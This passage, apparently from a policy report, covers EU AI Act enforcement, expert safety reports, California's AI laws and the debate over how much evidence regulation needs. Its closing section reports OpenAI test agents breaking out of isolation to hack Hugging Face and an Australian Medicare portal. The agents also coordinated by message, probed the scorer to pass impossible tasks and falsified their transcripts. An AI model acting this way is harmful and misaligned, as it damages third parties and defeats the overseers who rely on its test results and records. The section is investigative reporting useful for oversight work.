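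For an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission can ask for almost everything on the ladder of access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a developer can't satisfy a request with a service too slow for a proper test.

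The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as the evaluation requires. This should keep the testers' private questions from the developer even when it hosts the model. Each decision demanding access must specify the technical means and a deadline, and the access must suit the evaluation's purpose.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding access or corrective measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases in the same way. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, but it needs at least preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

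The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's owner, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion, about a thousand times the value of the entire tender. A developer can also be fined for refusing access, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

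### What developers have to report

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes these duties more specific. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. By the time it releases a model, it normally also submits a report on it, with the results of its evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes any findings from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none.

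The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. At least one developer has reported an incident under the Act. OpenAI notified the EU after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

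Developers choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed. As of May 2026, when Christoph wrote, Meta had not. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other developers more requests for information.

Critics say the developers had too much influence over what they would have to report. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers were American companies, while some 350 civil society groups, academics and European businesses had more restricted access. The Commission answered that everyone had an equal opportunity to take part. Consulting developers was sensible because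 they know best what they can report, but that knowledge also makes it easy for them to argue against questions they would rather not answer.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the specialist news service MLex had reported the requests on 26 August.

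Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), an MLex report, instead gives the figure of more than 30 companies for requests about safety, security and training combined. If Mondaq's account is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have received the safety questions.

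The Commission has not named the recipients of its requests. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly had to explain how they test for cyber risks and stop models from taking unsanctioned action. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A developer that received no request has therefore not necessarily satisfied the office.

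It is also not entirely clear how binding the requests were, since Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems under the Act, a company can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a false answer. But Mondaq describes no such exception for developers of general-purpose models and calls the requests legally binding. Christoph also says developers who fail to respond face fines.

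Arab48, an Arabic news site, reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October and noted that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and has discussed this with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine by early December. That is not unusually slow for the Commission, which opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

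### What a small staff can check

The unit that oversees the riskiest models has few staff, and Christoph thinks even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to assess those models. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for overseeing general-purpose models by 2030. Besides reading model reports, the AI Office's staff supervise AI systems that a developer builds on its own model and AI systems built into very large online platforms.

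Developers write most of the documents that these staff will read. The threat of a fine should deter outright lies, but it does less to address weak tests that developers report honestly or risks they never thought to test for.

The right to demand access helps because it lets the office check some of the claims for itself. Suppose a model report makes 50 checkable claims, and five are wrong. If staff pick ten at random, they have a 69 per cent chance of including at least one wrong claim. The developer doesn't know which ten they will pick, so it has a reason to be careful with all 50. If only one claim is wrong, the chance falls to 20 per cent, so random checks are better at exposing a careless developer than at finding a single serious mistake.

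Officials can compare a claim about a past test with the developer's records in an afternoon, but checking a claim that a model can't help build a weapon may take weeks of testing. The contracts should shorten the second kind of check because the office will already have tests to run. Like UK AISI, the office will still need its own experts to judge the contractors' work.

### Whether a contractor's result would survive a challenge

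The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know how a court would treat an evaluation by a contractor. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It also has to share the documents it relies on. If the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can challenge it in the Court of Justice of the European Union.

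A developer disputing an evaluation would probably question the contractor's independence first. When the Commission appoints an expert to carry out an evaluation, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, staff and resources. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically disqualify them, which is probably unavoidable in such a small market. The regulation does not apply this check to companies that only write the test questions, although biased questions could be as damaging as a biased evaluator.

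The lawyers could also attack the score. Suppose the threshold for concern is 60 per cent and the model gets 66 of 100 questions right. Wilson's method puts its true success rate between 56 and 75 per cent, so the true rate may be below the threshold. With 264 right out of 400, the range is 61 to 70 per cent, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a score above the threshold. But a longer test wouldn't show that a model becomes dangerous at 60 per cent. The Commission would have to defend that choice of threshold with the reasoning from the workshops.

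Private tests are harder to defend in court because the developer has a right to see the evidence against it. The Commission can black out confidential parts of a document in the developer's copy and show the full version only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass it on. This is a reasonable compromise, but more people would see the test questions with each case, and the Commission might want to replace them afterwards. It could instead try to withhold a test by classing it as an internal document, but the developer would then have good grounds to complain that it could not respond to the evidence.

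Even a flawless test showing that a model is capable of something dangerous might not justify a fine, because the developer must also have broken a rule, for example by failing to assess the danger or misleading the Commission about it. Under Article 93, however, a serious systemic risk can be enough for the Commission to require a developer to reduce it. Contractors' results will therefore probably be more useful for getting a model fixed than for punishing its developer. They could still support a fine if they contradicted what the developer had told the office, provided that the contractors hadn't just been better at eliciting the model's capabilities.

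### Secrecy and burden

According to the two lobbying monitors, large American technology companies called the Code "regulatory overreach" that would "stifle innovation". Preparing access for the Commission takes engineers away from other work, and a developer may have to do similar work for several governments.

According to the European Commission, researchers at its AI Office and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, have written a paper that describes choosing an evaluation as a trade-off between how much it reveals and how much time, computing power and sensitive access it needs. An official could start with a test that needs little of these and demand the model's weights only if the result left an important question open. The heaviest duties also fall only on developers of the most capable models, who can best afford them. The burden therefore seems manageable if the office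 chooses its tests well, though the Commission itself decides how much access is appropriate.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because if the Commission demanded a copy of a model's weights, thieves would have another place to steal them from. Before appointing experts, the Commission has to check that they can keep information secure, and it can dismiss those who don't. It can also inspect a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

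But the power to switch off logging weakens these protections. Developers use logs to notice when someone is copying files or looking at things they shouldn't, and an intruder could gain access to an assessor's account. The Commission could keep its own sealed log, which the developer could examine after a suspected leak. The log would also show exactly how the Commission ran the test, which the Commission would need if the developer challenged the result in court.

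## Expert reports and the dispute over how much evidence is enough

The European Union adopted the AI Act before its AI Office had tested any frontier models. Lawmakers in that position depend on experts to tell them what the existing research shows. Two prominent reports of this kind are the International AI Safety Report, backed by about 30 countries, and a report that the governor of California requested in 2024. Neither team set out to test models itself, but both had to consider how strong the evidence of a danger should be before a government acts on it.

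### A report for thirty governments

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Britain, as the host, asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

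Britain pays for at least part of the work. UK AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and supplies nine of the secretariat's 14 staff. Stotles' *International Resource* lists a £720,000 contract for Mila to recruit the experts for the 2025/26 report. The UK government (2025) says it will keep providing the secretariat until the countries agree on a long-term home for it.

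Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Under the rules for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio should seek consensus and decide himself if the panel can't agree. Members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix. The UK government said that bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired these rules, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's nominees can't block a sentence. This makes the report quicker to finish and harder for a government to soften, though governments may feel less bound by it.

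The list of countries that nominated experts for the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States, where most leading developers are based. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back this edition, although it had backed the first.

The 2024 rules also forbid policy recommendations, probably because China and the EU can agree more easily on what a model can do than on how to regulate it. But the choice of subjects can still influence policy. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, so a minister who reads only that edition will learn less about discrimination than a reader of the previous one. Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

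Readers can check the report more easily than most of the government tests described so far, because it cites published research and marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers, but the team had no special access to models.

### Keeping up with the technology

To stay current between annual editions, Bengio's team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. One covered capabilities, and the other, the "Second Key Update" (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), covered safeguards. The 2026 edition covered evidence published before December 2025.

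Its forecasts still went out of date quickly. Experts saw a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 AI models would solve 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

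A report on a single event can appear sooner. In September 2026 the United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, reported on the break-in at Hugging Face about ten weeks after it happened. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes him saying that the conditions for losing control of an AI had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two reports define the term differently, which reduces the apparent conflict between these statements. In the February report, losing control means that nobody has a clear way to regain it. The United Nations panel set a lower bar, requiring only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

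For the longer term, the 2026 edition uses four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Are useful assistants that can work on a computer and correct some of their errors | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
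| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction | The growth in computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own plans | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but do not say how likely each one is. This leaves a minister to prepare for a technology that may hardly change or may overtake human experts within four years. The report does cite a pilot study of one route to the fastest scenario. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20 per cent chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, people with a record of good predictions on many subjects, gave 8 per cent.

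The report describes the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive data. Evidence about remedies is often thin too, so a government could be right about a danger and still pass a law that does little about it. In one study, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share of those videos that people correctly identified from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent, which means people still missed most of them.

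### From a veto to a law in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. He also asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, for advice on what to do instead.

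Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, took comments and finished it in June. The final version takes no position on any bill. Its account of the risks builds on the first International AI Safety Report and adds that the evidence had grown since the draft. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test.

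Under the motto "trust but verify", the report recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices and that outsiders check what they publish. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the law with the report's main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices and tests | The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
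| Whistleblowers get legal protection | Developers may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger |
| Someone collects reports of harmful events | Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Outsiders evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | The largest developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any, and evaluators get no new protection |
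| The thresholds for regulation can change | State officials suggest changes every year, but only the legislature can make them |
| Developers say more about how they acquire data | Not covered |

Not all of the law came from the report. Wiener introduced SB 53 before even the draft report came out, with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure rules in July, a few weeks after the final report, and said they followed its recommendations. In Weiss's terms, this is unusually close to research leading directly to a decision. The report may also have given Newsom political cover to sign a bill from the senator whose last one he had vetoed.

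The report acknowledges that it did not settle the scientific question. Some of the experts it describes thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. But the report changed the question lawmakers faced. They could support SB 53 if they believed only that the state knew too little about the largest models, whereas SB 1047 had required them to believe that those models were dangerous enough to restrict. Despite the experts' support, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it.

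### The case for waiting for proof

The veto was part of a wider argument about how much proof regulation needs. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect statements from the side they oppose. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to check it against.

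Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that already posed by older technologies. Marginal risk matters because if a novice can get the same instructions from a search engine as from a chatbot, restricting chatbots inconveniences millions of people and stops hardly anyone. The California report also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and warns that burdensome rules can favour large companies over start-ups.

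But marginal risk is hard to measure, as Active Site's trial showed, and even an accurate measurement can mislead. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases add up over successive releases of open-weight models. If each new model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by 10% compared with the models already available, a regulator might reasonably approve every one, but after ten releases the chance would be 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰).

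### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof will lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for the industry or taken its money.

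Events without precedent are a particular problem. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the method used earlier for failed cyber attacks, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent. That record was reassuring, but far too short to justify ignoring a warning.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to document and report their safety tests. They concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules generate the missing evidence.

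They propose 15 goals. The first is for governments to set up AI institutes. Developers would have to register frontier models and document:

- what each model is for, and its scale
- their own risk assessments
- independent risk assessments
- plans to reduce risks
- monitoring after release
- security measures
- computing resources
- procedures for shutting a model down

The authorities would get these documents in full, and the public would get redacted copies. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The last three goals are labeling AI-generated content, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

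The authors checked seven jurisdictions against this list in February 2025. Counting up their results gives the following totals.

| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |

These totals include proposals that had not become law. Such proposals account for all of Brazil's score, both of the partly met goals in the United States and one of China's. The comparison also leaves out American states. California's SB 53 has since met at least four of the goals there: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

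The number of legal duties is a poor measure of how much a government knows. Britain met only one goal, yet UK AISI has published some of the most detailed independent tests of frontier models. The EU met nine, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 18 months later. But the British evidence depends on goodwill, as the interruption in September 2026 showed, so legal duties may matter more when relations are bad.

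Developers might complain that 15 goals are too many. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, but this answer is weaker for smaller companies that have made no such promises. Developers might also fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the documents persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. Their argument about the quality of the documents is less convincing. They expect courts and the public to punish careless documentation, but a company's lawyers could respond by making every document as vague as the law allows.

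### Where the two sides agree

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani wrote with 16 others in 2024, says that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers commit themselves heavily. Casper and colleagues call the paper's milestones too vague to use, and object that five of its authors did not disclose ties to AI companies. Two of those five, Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, whose title page lists them only under Stanford University. Newsom had a right to know about any such interests when he weighed the report's advice, though they would not make the advice wrong, and some of it would burden the industry.

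In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group, including the three leaders of the California report, published more specific proposals in *Science*. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* recommends that governments encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also recommends strengthening society's defences and building consensus among scientists. Much of this matches the 15 goals. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so the two camps can evidently agree on how to describe the evidence.

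The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive regulation, such as whether a government should be able to stop a release because of a danger that nobody has yet observed. The California report is closer to Casper's position, despite its attention to marginal risk. It argues that predictions and simulations count as evidence, and notes that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. The harm from a nuclear weapon is easier to predict than most AI risks, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands how a frontier model will behave.

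### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The California report describes both cases in more detail. By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The first American warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Similarly, Exxon's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company described such predictions as speculative.

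Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies or that AI will follow the same course, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency. Smokers were already dying in large numbers when the tobacco companies began to spread doubt, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened, so a person who says the evidence for one is thin may simply be right. Some developers have also publicised alarming findings about their own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

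The analogies also come from a biased sample, since in both cases the people who raised the alarm turned out to be right. Other alarms were false, such as the one in 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. Some of them developed a rare nerve disorder linked to the vaccine. Any estimate of how often early action is worthwhile would have to include such cases too.

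The two histories do support a narrower claim, that a government shouldn't rely on a company's account of its own product. The California report's third main case, the internet, is more relevant to timing, because it shows that delay can do harm even when nobody hides the risks. The internet's designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program spread out of his control to between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines. By then the basic design was hard to change.

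### When waiting pays

An example shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose officials see a 20 per cent chance that some danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will do £20 billion of damage, £2 billion of it in the first year. A rule that prevents all further damage costs £2 billion. Officials can also wait a year for a study that costs £0.1 billion and never raises a false alarm, and adopt the rule only if the study finds a danger.

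| Choice | Calculation (£ billion) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.2 × 20 | 4.0 |
| Act now | 2 | 2.0 |
| Wait for a study that always detects a real danger | 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 | 0.9 |
| Wait for a study that misses a real danger 40 per cent of the time | 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 18) | 2.2 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then act | 0.2 × 2 + 2 | 2.4 |

Waiting for the reliable study is by far the best choice, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the government will save the cost of an unnecessary rule. This is the strongest argument for requiring proof first. But waiting without gathering evidence is worse than acting at once, and waiting for a study loses its advantage if the study misses a real danger more than about a third of the time. Active Site's laboratory trial would have missed a true doubling of novices' success more than half the time.

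Process rules can be worth their cost here. If better reporting by developers reduced the share of real dangers that the study misses from 40 to 10 per cent, the expected cost of waiting would fall from £2.2 billion to £1.2 billion. That is £0.8 billion less than the cost of acting now, so the reporting rule would be worth having if it cost less than £0.8 billion.

The speed of the harm matters as much as the quality of the study. Even with the reliable study, waiting is no longer worthwhile if a real danger would do more than £7.5 billion of damage in the first year. The release of a dangerous open-weight model could be an extreme case, because a rule adopted a year later might prevent none of the damage.

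A government may also be able to reverse its decision. Suppose the rule costs only £0.4 billion in its first year and the government can drop it if the reliable study finds no danger. Acting now and reviewing the rule a year later then costs £0.8 billion (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6), slightly less than waiting. That result depends on the government's willingness to drop the rule, and Bengio and colleagues describe early rules that outlive their purpose as one danger.

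## What governments learned after two incidents with OpenAI agents

Governments that wait for better evidence of AI risks may get it from an accident. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not told them to do either. Officials could then study real break-ins, but they learned most of what they know about them from OpenAI.

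| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The victim noticed | By 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public heard | 16 July | Late September |

### How OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. Most of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they began reaching the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

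Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, and later updated it to say that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its findings (OpenAI, 2026).

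OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted these events from the technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages and got round limits on internet access, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests two days later.

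On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw in that service to the company that makes the software, as is routine in computer security. There was no equally established procedure for reporting what the agents had done, and OpenAI does not appear to have told any government about their actions before the attack.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Their joint report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the test had contributed.

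OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident. A regulator would probably have asked these questions first.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and question its researchers. OpenAI eventually gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators estimated from these records that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack.

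The extra visits changed the findings. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and they learned that the name referred to an agent, usually one that had organised much of the other agents' work. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, they would have written their report without knowing this.

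To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced all 100, up to 3 per cent of the rest could have come from agents they knew nothing about, according to the 3/n rule used earlier for failed cyber attacks.

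At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, also contained false entries. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so some of them worked out how to falsify them. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

There were too many transcripts for people to read in six days, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They caught it making mistakes and describing a deceptive act too favorably. They did not catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

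METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in influenced some of their decisions about what to write.

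### Two explanations of one attack

OpenAI says that the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, when it reported on Hugging Face's own study of the attack. METR and Redwood, however, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, and many agents had already decided that theirs was one of these and were looking for a way to pass without solving it.

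The two explanations call for different responses. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by storing the answers somewhere safer. If agents try to deceive whoever marks the test, the developer and any government that relies on its test results have reason to doubt the other results too.

OpenAI's report is the only account of the missed warnings. METR and Redwood did not see it before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but outsiders can't tell whether it left others out. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

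### An email to a public inbox

The Australian break-in was much smaller. OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent got past the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the information the agent accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

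OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time in between "validating and investigating the facts".

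Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a government minister tabled on 23 November. Staff at Services Australia saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September. That day one of the minister's staff had asked whether the agency had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

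News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, then at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. The news then took another nine days to move through the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government.

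### What Australia could find out for itself

Once Services Australia knew where to look, it could do much of the investigation without OpenAI. Its testers confirmed the flaw, and its staff searched the portal's logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what the email described. On 18 September, officials told the minister that they had no evidence of access to personal information or of any continuing access.

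A website's logs record the requests it received, but seldom who made them or why. Only OpenAI's records could establish that one of its agents was responsible, what instructions the agent had, which safeguards it lacked and whether other agents had done the same elsewhere. The Signals Directorate had to ask the company for this information.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for more. The number of Australian government websites its agents were known to have reached rose from four in September to at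 least five in October. Australian officials could check each site's logs but depended on OpenAI to tell them which sites to check. UK AISI, which held the logs of its own July incident, published an account within about a week.

### Inquiries and reporting duties

At the October hearing, OpenAI explained the delay on the public record. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more before contacting those affected, and had learned that it should tell them sooner, even with partial information. But a committee can't easily check such testimony without logs of its own.

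American inquiries may be able to go further, because the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack probably didn't prompt it. Neither inquiry appears to have published findings by early December.

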